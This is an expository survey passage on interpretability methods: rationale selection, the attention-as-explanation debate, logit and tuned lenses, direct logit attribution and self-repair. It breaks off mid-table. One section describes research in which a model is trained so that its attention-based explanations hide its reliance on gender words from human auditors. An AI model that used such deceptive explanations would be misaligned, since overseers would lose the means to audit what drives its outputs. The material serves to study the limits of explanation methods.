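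The team's own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way. It reached 93.8% on the digits, and EVAL-X scored 86.7% on REAL-X's selections. When two radiologists compared four methods on chest X-rays, they ranked REAL-X first almost every time, although this mainly tests whether the selected regions make medical sense.

Such a predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, which is difficult because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. EVAL-X was trained on images where a coin toss decided whether to keep each of the 784 pixels. This practically never leaves just one pixel, so the L2X selections that EVAL-X scored were unlike its training inputs. The score is believable in this case because one pixel contains so little information, but for other short rationales, a low score could partly reflect a poorly trained evaluator.

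Training on random subsets also doesn't rule out encoding when rationales have to be short. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ lands heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c$ lands tails, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The rationale may show only one coin. If the selector uses $c$ to choose between showing $a$ and $b$, EVAL-X predicts the label with 90% accuracy, compared with 70% if the selector always shows $a$. EVAL-X therefore gives a higher score to the rationale that conceals the role of $c$.

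Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much the selection reveals beyond the selected values. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every rationale without encoding above every rationale with it, and they used it to find encoding in explanations that language models generated for the sentiment of film reviews. But even a rationale without encoding can leave the selector's choice unexplained. If a review calls a beer both "undrinkable" and "revolting", and either word is enough to determine the label, then keeping only "undrinkable" isn't encoding, but it doesn't show why the selector kept that word instead of the other.

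In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) keep the joint training but replace hidden features with values drawn at random from the data. Unlike a blank or a zero, a realistic substitute doesn't show the predictor exactly which features the selector has hidden. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. But the method draws each value independently, so the substitutes can form combinations that never occur in real data, and a powerful predictor could learn to spot them. The experiments covered artificial data, credit records, digits and gene measurements. In text, words drawn independently would often break the grammar, which would probably make the substitutes easier to detect.

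### Limiting the selector

The remaining option is to give the selector less opportunity to decide the answer. One approach, FRESH, trains the selector and predictor separately. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on film reviews, the positions of the words FRESH kept predicted its decisions 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the jointly trained model. They argue that a selector would act as a true summarizer only if it had no access to the task, and they knew of no model that met this condition.

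*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) selects features one at a time. At each step, its network produces the next selection, a prediction and a probability of stopping. If such a selector receives only the features it has already chosen, it can't classify the whole input before making its first choice, but that choice must be either random or the same for every input. This suits a table of patient records, where the selector could always start with age, better than a review, where no position reliably states the reviewer's opinion. An opaque network would still select each later feature.

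## Attention weights

Attention gives every word a weight, whereas a select-then-predict model drops some words. Anyone with access to the network can read these weights, so researchers often colour each word in a text by its weight to show which words a model relied on.

An attention head is a component that combines the vectors at several positions in a text. If $v_i$ is the vector that the head takes from position $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight of that position, the head's output is

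$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1 .$$

The head computes a score for each position from the vectors in the text, then rescales the scores into weights $a_i$ that are positive and sum to one. Its output is exactly the sum of the value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by its weight. In the classifiers that started the debate over attention, a linear layer with weights $w$ follows the head, so the logit is also an exact sum, with each position contributing $a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$. A heat map of the text shows only $a_i$ and leaves out $w \cdot v_i$.

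### Weights, contributions and words

Suppose a classifier of this kind gives the text "not worth it" a logit for "negative review":

| Word | Weight $a_i$ | $w \cdot v_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| worth | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The largest attention weight is on "it", but "worth" contributes four times as much, because a token's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its vector.

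The contributions can also mislead, because an encoder usually mixes information between positions before the attention layer, so $v_i$ rarely describes a single word. Here the vector at "worth" favours "negative" only because the encoder has combined it with "not". In "well worth it", the three products might be −1, −4 and −0.5, and the same weights would give a logit of −1.6 instead of 1.6. Replacing "not" with "well" would therefore change the logit by 3.2, although the table lists a contribution of only 0.1 for "not". In practice the weights would probably change too, because the head computes them from the same vectors.

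In a transformer, later layers transform the output of earlier attention heads. BERT, a Google language model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head in the second layer can take a large vector from a word, yet that vector may have no effect on the prediction after the later layers transform it.

### Replacing the weights of a trained model

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions, so the vector at each word can carry information about every other word.

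They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the word when the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the weights was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65, as one would expect if mixing was a large part of the problem.

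Jain and Wallace then kept the vectors and replaced the weights. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. They often found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was practically the same. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, a few words were strong evidence, and moving the weights away from them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map can't establish that a model made its prediction because of the highlighted words.

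In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance, regardless of how much the encoder had mixed information across them. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and recomputed the prediction.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item. But in the tested recurrent models that weighted whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in every dataset. This is partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

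Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the model's decision changed. They compared this with removing items in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better. Models with recurrent encoders, which mix information across the whole text, needed far more removals than models whose encoders mix only neighbouring words.

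### Retraining the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, and Jain and Wallace hadn't shown that any model would produce the substitutes. Searching for substitutes separately for each text also allows a lot of freedom, because the average film review had 179 tokens, each with its own weight, and the classifier outputs a single number. More fundamentally, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one.

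The substitutes are easy to find when the weights hardly matter. For example, if $w \cdot v_i$ is 2 at every position, any weights give a logit of 2. Wiegreffe and Pinter checked for this by training models whose weights were always equal. In distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones. They excluded this dataset and a similar one as poor tests of attention. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

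For the remaining datasets, they trained a complete new model to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. For each text, the training loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(a_{\text{new}} \,\|\, a_{\text{old}}),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the predictions and the second rewards a difference between the weights. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Its weights had a divergence of 0.405 from the originals, on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a single consistent model can reach the same predictions with substantially different weights, but getting close to the maximum difference cost more accuracy than Jain and Wallace's separate searches suggested.

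It is unclear how far this result generalises. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the training setup severely limits which alternatives the new model can find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same method on question answering and sentence inference, and it did not produce different weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a small network that processes each word separately and forced it to use weights from different sources:

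| Source of the weights | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Model retrained to have different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they are not arbitrary. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, the retrained model's weights were just as useful, but they also differed less from the originals than on the other three datasets.

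This is good evidence that attention finds informative words, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM uses them, because the small network receives different vectors. The retrained model's weights might suit its own mixed vectors and still be a poor guide to the importance of single words.

### Weights trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can conceal a model's reliance on particular words. They chose a set $I$ of words that the model was not supposed to use and added a penalty to the training loss,

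$$-\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in I} a_i\Bigr),$$

which grows as more attention goes to those words. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The team had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. An ordinary BERT classifier gave 13.9% of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", averaged over heads. The penalty reduced this to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A classifier trained without the gender words was 95.0% accurate, so the penalized one was evidently still using them.

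Three graduate students then read biographies highlighted according to BiLSTM models' attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 for ordinary ones. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the role of gender, but scored only 1.00 because they were mostly concentrated on one uninformative word.

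Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. On a task where pronouns alone determined the label, they trained a BiLSTM and then set the pronouns' weights to zero. It still classified over 99% of texts correctly because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A model without an encoder dropped to about 50% in the same test. Its pronoun vectors had grown longer during training, which made up for the smaller weights, since a weight 100 times smaller and a vector 100 times longer give the same product.

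The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. When the team added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and penalized attention to the review itself, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, although BERT's hardly changed. Attention is therefore a poor basis for an audit, since the company being audited controls the training, although the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces deceptive weights.

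### Weights that leave the output unchanged

Different attention weights can give exactly the same head output. Suppose three positions have one-number vectors 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce an output of 1, so the output alone does not determine which weights the head used.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long texts, a head's attention weights can normally be changed without changing its output. If the head's vectors have $d$ entries, keeping the output the same imposes $d$ equations on the weights, and making them sum to one adds another. A text with more than $d + 1$ tokens has more weights than equations, so some changes to the weights leave the output the same. All the weights start above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. In BERT, $d$ is 64, so this applies to any text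 longer than 65 tokens.

The head still computes one set of weights for each text. The proof shows that part of those weights may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues subtract that part and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, this subtraction turns both sets of weights into (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1. In BERT, the correlation between raw and effective attention falls as texts get longer.

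*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof largely leaves out how the size of the vectors used to compute a head's weights limits which weights the head can produce. It proposes encoders whose attention weights are easier to recover from the output.

Effective attention no longer sums to one, and its entries can be negative, so it's hard to read as a set of shares. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes "efficient attention", which subtracts only changes that preserve the sum. In the example, both sets of weights become one third at each position. The new weights can still be negative, although the paper claims to prove that they never are. With the same three vectors, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

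The experiments used the older type of classifier, with a single attention layer. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as follows from the algebra. But neither method removes two problems. Even unique weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and the layers after a head can turn different outputs into the same prediction.

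### Including the length of the vectors

A simpler correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measure $\lVert a_i v_i \rVert$, the length of each term in the head's sum after applying the layer's output matrix.

This changed a well-known finding about BERT. Several studies had reported that many heads give very large weights to the separator, a marker that follows each passage in BERT's input. In 992 Wikipedia excerpts, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the products of the two are small. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. Brunner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using effective attention, in which the separator's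 peak in the middle layers disappears.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relationship with word frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

The correction accounts for the length of the vectors but not their direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, or point in a direction that later layers ignore. For the last layer of a simple classifier, the contribution $a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$ accounts for direction, but it is still assigned to a position in the text rather than to the word originally there.

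People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue for using saliency methods, such as gradients and deletion, for this purpose because they measure the relevance of the inputs directly and cover the whole network. Attention conveniently gives one weight per word, but Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use it here. Their argument is strong for this purpose, although the impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues show that some popular saliency methods also have serious limits.

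### Tests on language models in 2026

Recent studies have extended the question from classifiers to models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a few heads that affected whether the model used the word.

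*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several messages inserted while a model is in a failing state. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. This comparison is also observational, because the study measured attention without changing it.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a design in which attention weights combine the outputs of earlier layers, not words. It removes components and measures the damage. In one type of sublayer, the source with the largest weight had 60% of the total, and removing it lowered log-probability by 1.25. The original word embeddings had less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered log-probability by 6.38. Average weight was therefore a poor guide to importance here as well.

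*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether behaviour follows attention. Its earlier experiments suggested that function words and punctuation help some models keep track of context. Dangal and Shakya therefore raised the attention scores of those tokens in every head and layer, confirmed that attention to them rose by 16 to 24%, and checked whether the models did better.

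GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters got worse by up to 5 points, though only two runs support that figure. Adding commas at clause boundaries helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions rather than how much attention they receive.

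The experiment is a useful check, but it doesn't justify such a general conclusion. The paper verifies the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90. Pushing every head in the same direction could also disrupt some heads while helping others.

A second test in the paper supports Dangal and Shakya's argument less clearly than they suggest. The models had to recall one of four invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller LLaMA model. Attention had faded by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in the LLaMA model, so the model that lost more attention also had worse recall. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict.

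*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) changes the attention weights of only a few chosen heads at the final position. It shifts their attention towards each of four answer options in turn and measures how often the model switches to that option. A control changes the vectors and keeps the weights fixed. This separates the two factors in $a_i v_i$, which boosting every head cannot do.

### What the two sides still dispute

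The two sides that began the debate agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with very different weights can make the same predictions on some tasks, and they warn against treating attention as the only faithful account of how a model links words to its output. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they substituted.

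Jain and Wallace think a model that has several plausible grounds for a prediction should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter think one plausible explanation can be enough, depending on what the user needs. That is reasonable if the purpose is to point a reader to relevant passages, but someone checking for gender bias needs to know whether the model used gender, and Pruthi and colleagues showed that a plausible heat map can hide whether it did.

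Researchers also disagree about whether attention is worth keeping as a tool. Naim and Asher think corrected weights should play an important part in explaining transformers. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test by removing whole heads. Such tests can show that a model depends on a head, but they don't identify the words whose information passed through it. Kadem and Zheng note that removal can also understate a head's importance, because another head may do the same job.

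## The logit lens and direct logit attribution

Attention weights describe what goes into a head. To find out what a head contributes to a prediction, researchers can follow its output to the end of the network, because a transformer builds its final hidden state by addition. At each position, the sum starts with the token's embedding. Each layer then takes in the running total, computes a vector from it and adds that vector to the total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the layers' outputs, the final hidden state is

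$$h = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n .$$

Each layer's term can be split further. A layer usually has an attention part and an MLP, a small feed-forward network. The attention part's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions.

### Splitting a logit among components

Most models normalize $h$ before the last linear layer, which means dividing it by a number $\sigma$ that is proportional to its length. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is the square root of the average squared entry of $h$. The normalization also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which can be folded into the output weights $w$. The logit is then

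$$\ell = \frac{w \cdot h}{\sigma} = \frac{w \cdot x_0}{\sigma} + \frac{w \cdot c_1}{\sigma} + \dots + \frac{w \cdot c_n}{\sigma} .$$

This calculation is direct logit attribution. The scale $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, but on any given input it is a single number, so the terms add up exactly. Suppose a model has two layers, hidden states with two entries, and weights $w = (2, 1)$ for some word:

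| Component | Output | Product with $w$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1 | (4, −3) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 2) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 15 | 3.0 |

The scale is $\sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$, so each product is divided by 5.

Steerling-8B splits its final state by concept, whereas direct attribution splits a model's final state by the component that produced each part. The labels require no guessing, since layer 2 did produce (2, 2), and the parts add up to the final state with no remainder. But the label "layer 2" identifies only where a vector came from, not what it represents or why the layer produced it.

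Layer 2's contribution of 1.2 is how much the logit would drop without that layer if the scale stayed at 5. In a real run, removing layer 2 changes the final state to (5, −1), which lowers the scale to about 3.6 and gives a logit of 2.5. The logit therefore drops by 0.5 instead of 1.2, even though there is no later layer whose output could change.

### Decoding an unfinished state

The logit lens applies the final normalization and linear layer to the running total partway through the network. After layer 1 in the example, that total is (5, −1), and the lens gives the word a logit of 2.5. Under direct attribution, the contributions up to that point add up to only 1.8, because it divides by the final scale rather than the scale after layer 1, which the lens uses.

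*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes the lens as running the model with every later layer's output set to zero. The model never does this, since its second layer takes (5, −1) as input and its output layer receives only (7, 1). A lens reading is therefore a hypothetical prediction, while direct attribution splits up a logit that the model computed.

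The lens became popular after a 2020 experiment on GPT-2, in which the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer. Training doesn't require this, since only the last state has to work with the output layer. The lens works less well on other models. In an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the latest input token instead of a plausible next token.

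They also compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average the model gives it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, a model with 160 million parameters differed from one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause is that later layers may add much the same vector on every input. The output layer comes to depend on that vector, and the lens leaves it out. The coordinates also drift, so a direction can mean one thing in an early layer and something else in the last. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer $l$:

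$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l) .$$

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model tested. Belrose and colleagues also found that deleting the hidden-state directions that most affect the tuned lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

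However, a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, not to show what a layer has already computed. If a hidden state contains only "France" and "capital", a lens could learn to turn that into "Paris" before any layer of the model has done so. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) avoids trained lenses because anyone who uses one has a second model to understand. Trained lenses remain a standard tool, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the logit lens, the tuned lens and a newer Jacobian lens in its survey of current methods.

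### Early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four language models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75% of texts, compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of those first-layer predictions differed from the model's final output. The team concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and then refine them.

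The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. If an early hidden state contains little information about the next word, a tuned lens can do no better than output overall word frequencies, so the guess could come from the lens. Gupta and colleagues ran checks to confirm that the readings reflect the information in the early layers, but finding little information in a state doesn't show that the model has made a guess.

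Another of their experiments doesn't rely on the lens. They took the hidden state from a prompt that asked whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the swap was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer. The answers changed at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers at the top, which is good evidence that the lens had found a real change in the model.

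### Vectors that steer without naming an answer

A hidden state can also determine the answer without containing a recognizable form of it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors for 12 tasks, such as forming plurals or naming a country's capital. Nadaf made each vector by taking the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average on prompts without any. Adding the vector to the hidden state at the end of a new prompt can make the model perform the task.

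Steering accuracy exceeded 90% in some models for plurals, past tenses and English-to-Spanish translation. But when Nadaf applied the output layer directly to the steering vectors, the 50 top-ranked tokens were mostly nonsense, and on average under 4% of them were correct answers to any example of the task. The vectors evidently work through later layers and have little direct effect on the right words. This makes sense because the same vector has to work for every noun or every country, and Nadaf describes it as an instruction to compute something.

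Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens in 72 pairings of a task and a model. In 10 of them, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time, but the lens didn't place the right token in its top ten that often at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state separately, closed 1 of 14 such gaps in a similar comparison. A small neural network trained to extract the answer closed 5 of the original 10.

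These gaps are weaker evidence against the lenses than they look. The lens readings came from runs without the function vector. The best reading for capitals came at layer 32, the last one, where the logit lens is the model's own output layer, so the lens hadn't missed an answer the model was about to give. With the vector added, the best reading was still only 7.8%. But Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens covered only the next one, so part of the gap could come from the scoring. The finding about the vectors' own top-ranked tokens doesn't depend on this comparison.

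### A contribution of 2 and an effect near zero

Function vectors have a large total effect on the answer but hardly any direct effect. A component can also have a large direct effect and hardly any total effect. Suppose an early head adds a vector that contributes 2 to the logit for "bottom", and a later head reads that vector and adds −0.95 times it. No other component uses the vector, and the scale stays fixed.

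| | Early head | Later head | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.0 | −1.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Early head removed, the rest held fixed | 0 | −1.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Early head removed, the rest recomputed | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Direct attribution assigns 2 to the early head, but removing that head lowers the logit by only 0.1, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. The later head would cancel the early head's output whichever word that output favoured, so its −1.9 is also misleading if read as evidence against "bottom".

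Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer transformer that remove an earlier head's output from the residual stream. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained at each later point. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer's attention heads, after which only about 12% was left. Six of that layer's eight heads typically removed about 91% between them. When the researchers subtracted the first-layer head's output from the vectors that these six heads combine, about 91% of it survived, so the removal depended on that output being in their input.

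The cancellation also appeared in the attributions. On 30 text samples, the first head's contributions correlated at −0.70 with those of the six erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of the first head's contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which direct attribution misleads. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct attribution credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head 300 unrelated texts, its contribution stayed about the same. The arithmetic is correct, but the contribution has nothing to do with the prompt. They chose words that this head's output already favoured, so the prompts show that direct attribution can mislead in one small model, but not how often it does.

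Larger models have a related pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two vectors of equal length, that means the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have the pattern.

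To test whether a layer was responding to the previous one, the team multiplied the previous layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The larger the factor, the more strongly the next layer opposed that output. It cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they haven't tested this. Because they measured hidden states rather than logits, it remains unclear how much of a typical direct attribution cancels out.

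### Self-repair

A component can also have little total effect because another one takes over when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, then recomputed every later layer's direct contribution to the word the model had ranked first.

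In their examples, removing an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and late MLP layers, which often lower the leading word's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Other researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

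McGrath and colleagues ask which component is then responsible for the output, the one that produced the effect or the ones that would have compensated. When the later component is a backup, direct attribution seems the better guide, because the original layer did supply its share of the logit on the normal run. When the later component erases the original layer's contribution, the removal test is the better guide. A component with a direct contribution of 2 and a total effect near zero could be either case. Changes in the later component's own contribution after the removal distinguish them. A backup's contribution rises from around zero, while an eraser's rises from a negative number towards zero.

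Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while running models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the logit.

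Part of the repair comes from the normalization scale alone. If the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale, then with no other reaction

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

This explains the puzzle in the two-layer example. Removing layer 2 shrinks the scale from 5 to 3.6. The first term adds 1.16 to the logit and the second subtracts 1.66, for a net loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

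A few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, for instance, the neuron that contributed most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons had been erasing the head's output and erased less when that output was removed.

These results are also a reason to be careful with removal tests. A model never trains with a head missing, and the rescaling is a side effect of the experiment, so it isn't evidence about what the head normally does. Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may be similar accidents.

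### A first step towards a circuit

The best argument for direct attribution is that it correctly answers the narrow question of how much each component's output added to a given logit on a given run. It also takes little compute, because one run of the model gives every contribution, while a removal test needs a separate run for each component. Researchers looking for a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task, can use the contributions to choose candidates and then test those by intervention.

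Self-repair usually does little harm to a circuit search because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, the search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in their measured effects rarely changes which ones stand out. The search can still misclassify borderline components or miss one whose loss the model fully compensates for. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions on prompts with different correct answers, which would have exposed the head that favoured "bottom" regardless of the text. They also recommend pairing attributions with interventions.

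Oskin tested this combination on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, splitting each logit among 46,080 neurons and attention channels. The contributions cancelled heavily, with the negative ones adding up to about 20 times the net total. In a typical prediction, the 53 largest positive contributions added up to 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. The smaller count leaves out thousands of positive contributions because negative ones offset them. Both counts come from the same exact sum, so having an exact sum doesn't determine how many components an explanation needs.

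When Oskin removed the components at the top of the list, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. The ranking was still useful, because removing the top 13 was typically enough to change the prediction, while removing equal numbers of random components changed it at most 5% of the time.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could produce the same word with everything else at that position switched off. The search started from the attribution ranking and typically found a set of eight. But the eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the word only 7% of the time. A component may add a lot to the logit only because of what it receives from earlier components, which can have almost no direct contribution of their own. Attribution graphs are meant to trace these earlier steps as well.

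## Linear accounts of a whole network for one input

Some methods include the earlier steps that direct logit attribution leaves out by continuing the sum backwards through every layer to the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. They fix the nonlinear parts of the network at the values they take on one input. The rest of the network is then linear, so its output splits exactly into contributions from that input.

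### One formula per region

The simplest case is a network of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on for an input $x$, every layer is linear, so the whole network equals

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$$

with no approximation. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive $W(x)$ and $b(x)$ directly from the network's weights. To get $W(x)$, they replace the weights into every inactive unit with zeros and multiply the layers' weight matrices together.

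Take a network with two inputs and two units:

$$A = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad B = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2), \qquad f = A + 2B .$$

When both units are on, $f = (x_1 - x_2) + 2(x_1 + x_2 - 2) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 4$. Unit $B$ switches off when $x_1 + x_2$ falls below 2, which leaves $f = x_1 - x_2$.

| Input | $A$ | $B$ | Formula | Contributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
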